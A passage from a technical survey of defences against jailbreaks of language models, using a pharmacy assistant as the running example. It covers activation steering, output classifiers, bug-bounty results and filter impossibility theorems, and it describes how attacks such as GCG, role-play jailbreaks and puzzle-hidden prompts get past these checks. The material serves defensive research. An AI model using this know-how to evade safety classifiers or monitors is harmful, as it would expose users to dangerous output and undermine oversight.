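The method may still be a good defence in practice, since its test results do not depend on the proof. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, with 70% of the tokens kept, it reduced the success rate of GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%. The success rates of two other automated attacks, TAP and AutoDAN, fell from about 70% to 1.5% or less.

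Other defences paraphrase the prompt several times and take a vote on the results. They have no certificate, and a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful. In Pratap and colleagues' test, the average attack success rate with one such defence was 16.00%, slightly higher than with no defence.

Chen and colleagues suggest that future certificates should measure distance by meaning instead of by tokens. That would require an exact rule for how far apart two texts are. For the pharmacy, the rule would have to put "Take two 20 mg tablets in the morning and two more at night" close to "Take 80 mg a day" and far from "Take 40 mg a day". A trained model could measure this distance, but an attacker could then look for texts it misjudges.

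## Activation interventions: exact changes inside the model, uncertain changes in behaviour

Texts with similar meanings often produce similar internal states in a model even when their wording differs, so these states may reflect meaning better than a count of edited tokens does. The effect of an activation intervention on these states is easy to prove, but its effect on the model's output is much harder to establish.

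### Concepts as directions

For each token, a layer computes several thousand numbers, called activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that the more strongly a concept is present, the further the point lies along its direction. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis.

The usual way to find a direction is to compare averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, did this with questions that had two possible answers, one of which showed a trait such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They recorded the activations at one layer for each question x, once with the answer that showed the trait, a(x, y₊), and once with the other answer, a(x, y₋). The steering vector is the average difference:

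v = average of [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)] over all questions x

The pharmacy could do the same with pairs of sentences, one recommending too high a dose and the other a safe one.

### Adding, projecting out and capping

Let h be the state at one layer and v a direction scaled to length 1. The component of h along v, written h·v, comes from multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. There are three common edits:

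- Adding a vector, h′ = h + αv, shifts the component by α.
- Projecting a direction out, h′ = h − (h·v)v, sets the component to zero.
- Capping, h′ = h − max(h·v − τ, 0)v, lowers the component to τ if it is higher and otherwise changes nothing.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) replaces max with min in the capping formula, which keeps the component at or above τ rather than at or below it. The direction runs from role-played characters to the model's default assistant persona, and the floor is meant to keep the model in that persona.

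Suppose a state has only two numbers and the direction for overdose advice is v = (0.6, 0.8). The state (2, 1) has a component along v of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The table shows what each edit does to this state and two others.

| State | Component | After adding −1 × v | After projecting out | After capping at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (1.4, 0.2), component 1 | (0.8, −0.6), component 0 | (1.1, −0.2), component 0.5 |
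| (5, 5) | 7 | (4.4, 4.2), component 6 | (0.8, −0.6), component 0 | (1.1, −0.2), component 0.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | (0.4, −1.3), component −0.8 | (0.88, −0.66), component 0 | (1, −0.5), component 0.2 |

An attacker's prompt that moves the state from (2, 1) to (5, 5) can overcome the added vector, because the component along v is still 6 afterwards. The same prompt doesn't help the attacker against projection or capping, because the two states differ only along v and each of these edits maps both to the same point. Capping also leaves the harmless state in the last row unchanged, so it should interfere less with ordinary answers.

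### What the edit proves

After projection, the component along v is h·v − (h·v)(v·v), which is zero because v·v = 1. Apart from rounding errors, this holds for every prompt. The proof is as certain as the one for constrained decoding, but it concerns a number inside the model rather than the text the customer reads.

Three further premises are needed to conclude that the behaviour is absent:

- The direction captures everything in the state that can lead to the behaviour.
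- Later layers do not rebuild what the edit removed.
- The link between direction and behaviour, found in a set of examples, also holds for unfamiliar inputs.

Even if all three held, plain sampling could still produce any token, so an activation intervention can make an overdose recommendation very unlikely but not impossible.

### Whether one direction captures the whole concept

Suppose the later layers in the example produce overdose advice whenever the first number in the state is above 0.5. The direction v is related to this rule but does not match it. Projection turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v, but the model still recommends an overdose because 0.8 is above 0.5. An attacker can also push the state at right angles to v, for example to (6, −2). Projection then gives (4.8, −3.6), whose first number is even further above 0.5.

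Something similar may happen in real models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, detected the concepts well. They ranked a text containing a concept above one without it about 94% of the time. But steering with the probes' directions scored an average of only 0.098 out of 2. A direction can therefore be good for recognising a concept but have little influence over it. The steering tests added concepts, so they do not directly show how well the same directions would remove one.

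Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured how much of a behaviour depends on a few directions. They gave four models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each model that strongly influenced its verdict. Replacing each neuron's value with its value for a matching statement of opposite truth reduced the model's preference for the correct verdict by only 53% to 57%, so much of the signal passed through other parts of the model. A direction computed from the whole state may capture more than one or two neurons do, but Lu and colleagues call the assumption that the assistant persona corresponds to a single linear direction "likely flawed".

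Overdose advice is probably a harder case than truth or persona. 80 mg is too much of one medicine but a normal dose of another, and the model may give the dose in tablets instead. The pharmacy could easily find a direction for large numbers, but there may be no direction for "more than the maximum for this medicine".

### Whether later layers restore what an edit removes

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another layer partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed the effect in several models but described it as imperfect and noisy.

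Ahmad and colleagues explain it without any repair taking place. In their account, some later units oppose the signal all the time, and removing the signal removes their opposition too. They describe a later unit's contribution to the verdict as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the earlier signal (1 in a normal run, 0 when removed, −1 when reversed) and "own" is the part that does not depend on it. A negative γ means that the unit works against the signal. Suppose a neuron adds 10 points to the score for "true", and a later unit with a γ of −4 takes 4 points away. Removing the neuron's signal then lowers the score by 6 points instead of 10.

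Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded clearly to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. For an operator, the edit achieves less than expected whether or not this counts as repair. Because the pattern is regular and the size of γ correlates with the model's weights, it may become possible to predict how much of an edit's effect will be lost. So far the evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task.

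Large models can also recover in the text they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards unrelated topics. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer, even though steering was still active. The four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no such restarts in 7,892 trials.

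Part of the explanation is that the model reads its own off-topic text as it continues. An unsteered model that started from such text corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of successful recovery under steering to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues warn that this self-correction could interfere with steering for safety. The wording of a prompt, which an attacker partly controls, can therefore affect how well steering works.

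### Whether the direction works on unfamiliar inputs

Tan and colleagues computed steering vectors with one prompt format and applied them after adding instructions to the system prompt or the user's message. The vectors often still worked, but on average less well, and for several concepts they failed. They carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for safety, where steering is usually meant to produce behaviour the model would not otherwise show.

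Changing the language can matter even more. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed Lu and colleagues' direction separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Sampling noise probably does not explain the low Swahili figure, because the directions from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886.

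The floor that Lu and colleagues set with English data did not transfer to the 30 other languages either. In each of them, the model's average state during ordinary answers was below the floor. Capping would therefore alter ordinary answers in Swahili that it would leave unchanged in English.

### The smallest change that satisfies a probe

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within limits, offers a way to choose the size of the edit. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, first train a linear probe at each layer to estimate the probability that a text has some unwanted property, such as toxicity. The probe has a list of weights w and gives the state h a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)). The operator sets a limit q, and every state with a probability of at most q counts as safe. If a state is outside the safe region, the software adds the shortest vector that brings it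 back to the edge:

θ = ((ln(q/(1 − q)) − w·h) / (w·w)) × w

If the state is already safe, θ is zero. The vector points along w because moving at right angles to w would make the change larger without affecting the probe's estimate. This method is the same as capping, except that the operator sets the cap as a probability.

For example, with w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 10 and the probe gives a probability of 99.995%. If q is 1%, the target for w·h is about −4.6. The software adds (−1.75, −2.34), which gives a state of (0.25, −1.34) and lowers the probe's estimate to 1%. The same calculation gives an estimate of 1% from any starting state. But the 1% is the probe's estimate for the edited state, not the chance that the text will be toxic.

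Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that the guarantee extends to the text if, for every possible state, the probe gives the same score that an evaluator would give the model's eventual output. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. Their probes were right about 90% of the time for toxicity and 80% for sentiment, on text similar to the probes' training data.

In the experiments, the method always moved the probe's estimates into the chosen range, but even the most extreme settings did not eliminate toxic or negative text. Another test steered models from English to Spanish, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that the output was Spanish. For Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.913 on prompts like the training data and 0.287 on computer code. The model often wrote in French or Portuguese instead of Spanish, perhaps because the probe had only learned to tell English from Spanish.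 The average for Llama-3-8B fell much less, from 0.987 to 0.889.

The number of layers the method controlled also mattered. For Mistral 7B, the average probability of Spanish was 0.57 when the method controlled one middle layer and 0.99 when it controlled all layers from the eighth onwards. This fits the evidence that later layers can undo a single edit.

Cheng and Amo Alonso write that the intervention is "only as good as the probes". An attacker would look for prompts that the probe misclassifies. If the pharmacy's probe misses an overdose stated as a number of tablets, θ is zero, so the assistant gives the advice unchanged even though the state never left the region that the probe classifies as safe.

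### Reliability and side effects in ordinary use

Steering can fail even without an attacker. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 data sets with two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and measured how the preference for the desired answer changed as the steering grew stronger. On several data sets, steering weakened that preference for almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation in the effect depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, although the examples used to compute the vectors were balanced between the two labels.

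*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two signs that a steering vector will be reliable: the activation differences used to compute it point in similar directions, and the activations with and without the behaviour form well-separated clusters. An operator can check both before using a vector, which helps to rule out poor vectors but does not show that a good one will work on every prompt.

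Steering also affects the quality of the text. In AxBench, a language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. The table gives average scores for some of the methods.

| Method | Score out of 2 |
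|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the best steering method | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated this method. When they used labelled data to help select the directions, its score came close to LoRA's, which would still leave it behind prompting.

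For every steering method in AxBench, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions, so an operator who increases the strength to stop more attacks should expect less useful answers. Prompting outperformed steering in AxBench, but the benchmark used ordinary instructions. Prompting might lose that lead under attack, because a customer's message can contradict a system prompt but cannot remove an added vector.

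### Results with hostile prompts

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that told the model to play a character likely to answer it. Without capping, the attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same kinds of question without the role-play led to harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

Capping activations reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They chose these settings based on results from the same tests, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

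This is a good result for a control that reduces performance so little, but it is far from a guarantee, because a 60% reduction from the original rates would leave 26% to 35% of the attacks working. Yoo and colleagues obtained a similar result in nine languages by adding a vector. With a well-known role-play jailbreak, the share of responses that gave clear and useful help with a harmful request fell from 51.1% to 22.9%.

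*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reports a much larger effect from editing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens as they enter the network. The method makes small random changes to the embeddings, sends the resulting answers to OpenAI's moderation service for scoring, and shifts the embeddings towards lower scores. It repeats this up to ten times per prompt. In tests on five models with 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 400 direct harmful requests, it eliminated nearly all the answers that the service flagged.

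As with InferenceGuard, the same score guided the method and measured its success, so a harmful answer that the service missed would count as safe. The method gives the customer a better chance of a usable answer than withholding flagged answers does, but it requires generating several answers for each message.

None of the three studies adapted its prompts to the defence. Adaptive attackers have defeated defences that read or alter internal states, and *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists brittleness against such attackers as an open problem. A pharmacy that runs its own copy of an open model could still use capping to make role-play attacks less likely to succeed, but a pharmacy that uses a model through an online service usually cannot edit the activations.

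## Output classifiers: what a measured error rate establishes

A pharmacy that cannot edit the model's activations can still use an output classifier to check each answer before the customer reads it. There is no proven limit on how often a classifier is wrong about free text, so people usually justify using one by counting its errors in a test.

### From a score to a decision

Many classifiers are language models with one extra output, a number z that is higher for text that looks more harmful. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the text if the score is above a threshold.

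Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a classifier that therefore gives a new score after every token. Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. The words already on the screen remain visible. With "Take two 20 mg tablets in the morning and two more at night", those words would do no damage, because the overdose appears only at the end.

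Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more good ones. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 10 recommend an overdose. The table uses invented error rates.

| Threshold | Overdose answers missed | Good answers blocked | Missed per day | Wrongly blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.05% | 2 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 500 |
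| 0.1 | 1% | 5% | 0.1 | 5,000 |

Overdose answers are so rare that most blocked answers are good ones at every threshold. A miss rate also means little without the false refusal rate, since a classifier could avoid all misses by blocking every answer. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals under fixed limits. The limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats.

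### What each kind of classifier reads

Suppose a customer writes "I took 40 mg this morning. What about tonight?" and the assistant answers "Take the same again." Four kinds of classifier would have different information about this overdose:

- An input classifier reads only the customer's message, which is a reasonable question.
- An output-only classifier reads only the answer, which contains no dose.
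- An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the message, so it can work out that the total is 80 mg.
- A linear probe reads the model's internal states, which depend on both the message and the answer so far.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, replaced separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier for this reason. The drawback is that an exchange classifier's input includes the attacker's own words, so the attacker can try to influence its output directly.

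A probe needs very little extra computation because it reads states the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, also says that internal states are much harder to manipulate than the final output. That may be true of this probe, but adaptive attackers have defeated other defences that read internal states.

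The final system in the 2026 study screens every exchange with a probe. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier, and the system blocks or allows each of these based on a weighted average of the two results. Screening with the probe first saves a great deal of computing, but the system misses any harmful exchange that the probe doesn't flag, because the classifier never examines it.

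On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than either alone, and their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. If each missed 1% of harmful exchanges independently, both would miss one in 10,000. An operator cannot assume independence under attack, because an attacker looks for exchanges that both miss.

### What a clean test shows

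Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that a test finds no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. The two-sided bound, used earlier when discussing Nazeri and colleagues, is about 3.7/n at the same confidence.

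If the pharmacy runs 3,000 trials without a failure, p could still be as high as about 0.1%. An attacker who makes m independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for 10 attempts, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. So even after 3,000 clean trials, an attacker could still be more likely than not to succeed within 1,000 attempts. To keep that attacker's chance below 1%, p would have to be below about one in 100,000, and showing this would take about 300,000 clean trials. Reducing m, the number of attempts, is often easier, for example by closing accounts after a few blocked messages, although attackers can open new ones.

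Public test sets are much too small for bounds of this kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the chance that a model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would show no failures in a test. The chance is 73.1% on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and 59.4% on the 520 requests in AdvBench. Bringing it below 5% would take more than 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets in the paper has 2,100.

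A clean test also cannot show whether every message has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer past the classifier, or whether one message in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, anyone who finds a working message can reuse it and share it.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some harmful answers appear only when a tester asks the same question thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on the StrongREJECT requests, without any jailbreak or classifier. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

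Some of this increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly labels one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model being tested gave only harmless answers.

Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer the model's activations to create an unsafe version, draw answers from that version, and correct for the difference. If Q(y | x) is the probability of answer y under the unsafe version, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

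p(x) ≈ average of h(y) × P(y | x) / Q(y | x) over answers drawn from Q

Suppose only one answer is harmful, and its probability is 0.0001 under the original model and 0.2 under the unsafe one. In 500 samples from the unsafe model, it appears about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the average is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the probability under the original model. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

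Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. An operator also needs to know about prompts that nobody has tested.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the most dangerous prompts in a small test. For n prompts with one answer each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

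1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

Often, most of this risk comes from the few prompts with the highest p(x). Jones and colleagues found that these highest values follow a regular pattern as the number of prompts, n, grows. They score each prompt as −ln(−ln p(x)), fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of n, and extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a p(x) of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The straight line implies the same factor for each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the exponent is 2.25 at 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 is therefore about 2%.

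Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Such a forecast is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release, but it is an extrapolation, not an upper bound. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The attackers in the study did not adapt to the model, and Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may.

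### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control offers a proof instead of an extrapolation. The method, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss on the next example below a chosen level α. The loss can never exceed some value B, and making the threshold stricter must never increase it. Let R(λ) be the average loss on n calibration examples at strictness λ. The method picks the smallest λ for which

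(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

For the pharmacy, the loss is 1 when the classifier misses an overdose recommendation and 0 when it catches it. With 999 example overdose recommendations and α at 1%, the rule selects the most lenient threshold that misses at most 9 of them. The chance of missing the next overdose recommendation is then at most 1%.

The proof adds the next example to the 999 and uses the most lenient threshold that misses at most 10 of the 1,000. This threshold depends only on which examples are in the set, not on their order. If the next example is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, it has at most a 1% chance of being one of the misses. The pharmacy's actual threshold misses at most 9 of the first 999, and therefore at most 10 of the 1,000, so it is at least as strict and the bound holds for it too.

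Exchangeability is the assumption that every order of the examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. An adaptive attacker violates it by choosing the next example after the pharmacy has set the threshold, specifically because the classifier misses that example. The 1% figure was correct for a random overdose recommendation, but it doesn't apply to text chosen this way. If the attacker finds one of the 9 missed texts, the classifier misses it every time.

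Angelopoulos and colleagues also bound the effect of a change in distribution. They sum the total variation distances between the new example and each calibration example, multiply the sum by B, and add the result to α. Each distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With 999 calibration examples, a distance of 0.001 from each raises the bound above 1. If the examples are independent, a simpler argument adds the distance only once. If an attacker always sends the same text, the distance is close to 1, so neither bound is useful.

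The method can cover an attacker who is limited to a fixed set of changes. The operator counts a calibration example as missed if any permitted variation of it gets past the classifier, and the same proof applies. Like a guarantee based on an edit budget, this one doesn't cover changes outside the permitted set.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that a conformal guarantee for language models held on ordinary data but failed when an adversary exploited the models' tendency to go along with other people's opinions.

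Two recent papers apply related statistics to language-model safeguards. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) turn a general-purpose model into a classifier with a system prompt. Such a classifier may give only a yes or no, leaving no threshold to adjust, so they choose among prompts instead. In the simpler of their two methods, they write 20 prompts, calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound on each one's miss rate, and keep the most permissive prompt whose bound meets the target. Picking the best of 20 favours lucky results, so they divide the allowed chance of error by 20 for each bound.

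Their second method rewrites prompts in response to earlier results. On a prompt-injection data set with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and a target of at most 10% missed attacks, it missed 1% of attacks but blocked 22% of harmless inputs. Jawad and colleagues state that their certificate does not cover adaptive attackers or repeated attempts, but they did test repeated attempts with an older model as the judge. A prompt certified at 10% missed at most 7% of attacks even when the attacker had 100 tries at each, while two prompts without certificates missed 80%. However, the certified prompt blocked 42% of harmless inputs, which probably explains much of its robustness.

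*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks an answer as the model writes it and goes back to rewrite any part that a safety classifier flags. Its guarantee bounds the average score from that classifier, not the rate of harmful answers. A harmful answer that the classifier scores as safe therefore adds nothing to the certified risk, as with the cost model in InferenceGuard.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

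Sharma and colleagues built several systems, and their best-known results come from more than one of them. One was a prototype designed to withhold information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak for it, with rewards of up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak here means a single technique that gets the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes it unusable as a product.

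A later system, aimed only at chemical weapons, was much more practical. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and used 23.7% more compute. Anthropic reports that jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% on a fixed set of recorded and machine-generated attempts. No participants tried to adapt their attacks to the new system.

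If the 5,681 attempts in the test set were independent, the 95% interval around 4.4% would be about 3.9% to 5.0%. They were not independent, because they all targeted the same ten questions and combined a limited set of techniques. Even if the 4.4% rate is accurate, it is high when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about 16 attempts.

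The prototype's test also exposed a fault outside the classifier. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the software had sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. According to Anthropic's later summary, a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers did find one universal jailbreak.

### The January 2026 study

Cunningham and colleagues ran a separate bounty campaign for each of four systems. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table adds exact 95% Poisson intervals, a standard way to express uncertainty about counts of rare events.

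| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.050% |

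The final system has the lowest rate, but its interval includes the older system's rate of 18.7. If the two were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The data therefore cannot establish that the final system is more robust than the older one, let alone how the three newer systems rank. Together, the newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the older system, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that examining the whole exchange helps.

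Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat queries as independent, although one skilled person may send thousands of related ones. The campaigns also differed in ways besides the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions for the last two campaigns, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

A rate of 5 per million reflects how many queries the participants made for each discovery, not how often a jailbreak works once someone has found it. A discovered technique may work repeatedly. At the estimated rate, another campaign of 198,000 queries would have a 63% chance of finding at least one high-risk vulnerability. Across the interval, that chance ranges from 2.5% to 99.6%.

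The evidence about refusals is much firmer, because it comes from a month of real traffic. The final system flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% in the 2025 study. Most of this improvement is not due to the new design, since Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older classifiers refused only 0.073%. Some users may see higher rates than the average. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in false refusals on chemistry questions, and a pharmacy's customers would ask many questions close to the forbidden topic.

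In an estimated 1,736 hours, no participant found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets the final system to answer all eight questions with half the detail. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one per 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. This bound applies to people with the participants' skills, tools and incentives.

In the bounty programme for the two-stage version, no single jailbreak got answers to all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. More hours from the original participants would have tightened the statistical bound for people like them, but that bound still would not have applied to the experts.

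## Proofs that no filter can catch everything

The classifiers that guard chat services usually run much faster than the models behind them. Several impossibility theorems limit when an operator can prove that such a classifier lets nothing harmful through, though each theorem depends on premises that may not fit a given system. Testers can still measure how often attackers get past a classifier.

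### Filters much faster than the model

The best-known result comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, which they revised as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their main theorem concerns input filters, which either reject a prompt or pass it to the model. It has four premises:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. If the model takes about t steps per token, the filter takes far fewer than t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
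- The filter has no access to the model's internals. Its developers can train it on data and on the model's answers to their queries, but it cannot read the weights.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed it in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future". Doubling the difficulty t doubles the time it takes to open the puzzle but hardly changes the time it takes to create it. Someone who can take only t^ε steps learns essentially nothing about the message. Extra processors do not help, because each step needs the result of the previous one.

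Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. The 1996 version relies on a conjecture about arithmetic with large numbers that has held up for decades, although a large quantum computer would break the puzzle. The full proof uses this version, and Ball and colleagues leave open whether other puzzles of this kind would also work.

The premise about variety excludes cases where a filter could rely on a list of allowed messages. If customers could send the pharmacy's assistant only 300 fixed questions, a filter could compare each message with the list and block everything else. Customers who write freely send too many different messages to list.

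From these premises, Ball and colleagues prove that for every model M and every varied source of harmless prompts, there are a model M′ and a source of attack prompts with three properties:

- M′ responds to the attack prompts almost exactly as M responds to openly harmful requests.
- M′ behaves just like M on nearly all harmless prompts.
- No filter that meets the premises can tell the attack prompts from harmless ones noticeably better than by guessing.

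A filter that blocks 2% of harmless prompts would therefore block about 2% of the attack prompts. Tests with ordinary messages would not expose M′ either. The proof depends on the difference in computing power, since M′ has time to open a puzzle and the filter does not.

The theorem does not establish how large the difference must be in practice. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a safety filter from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. But if ε were 0.5 and a model took 10¹² steps per token, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than 10⁶ steps. A filter that took a hundredth as many steps as the model would take 10¹⁰, too many for the theorem to apply. The paper gives no value for ε, and its result describes how running times grow, so an operator cannot use it to decide whether a particular filter is too small.

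### Outputs whose harm is hard to judge

An output filter reads the answer, so if a disguised request makes the pharmacy's assistant write "Take 80 mg a day", the filter can block it without understanding the request. For output filters, Ball and colleagues therefore add the premise that harmfulness itself may be hard to compute. They imagine a measure of the harm an answer eventually does in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can consult and which may take far longer to evaluate than either can run. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

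One proof shows that for every model M and prompt x, there are a model M′ and a measure of harm such that M′ answers harmful prompts with text the measure rates as harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish this text from M's answers to x, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

The theorem's proof constructs the measure of harm along with the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this explicit in its restatement, which starts with one pair of model and measure and constructs another. The theorem therefore does not apply to a definition of harm that the operator has already fixed, such as a dose above 40 mg. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are "trivial to construct" when harm is easy to determine.

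They also prove versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker. These versions need weaker assumptions and defeat stronger input filters. In the table, "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial. One-way functions are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse.

| Filter checks | Attacker has | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | No key | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
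| Prompts | A public key that belongs to the model | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption |
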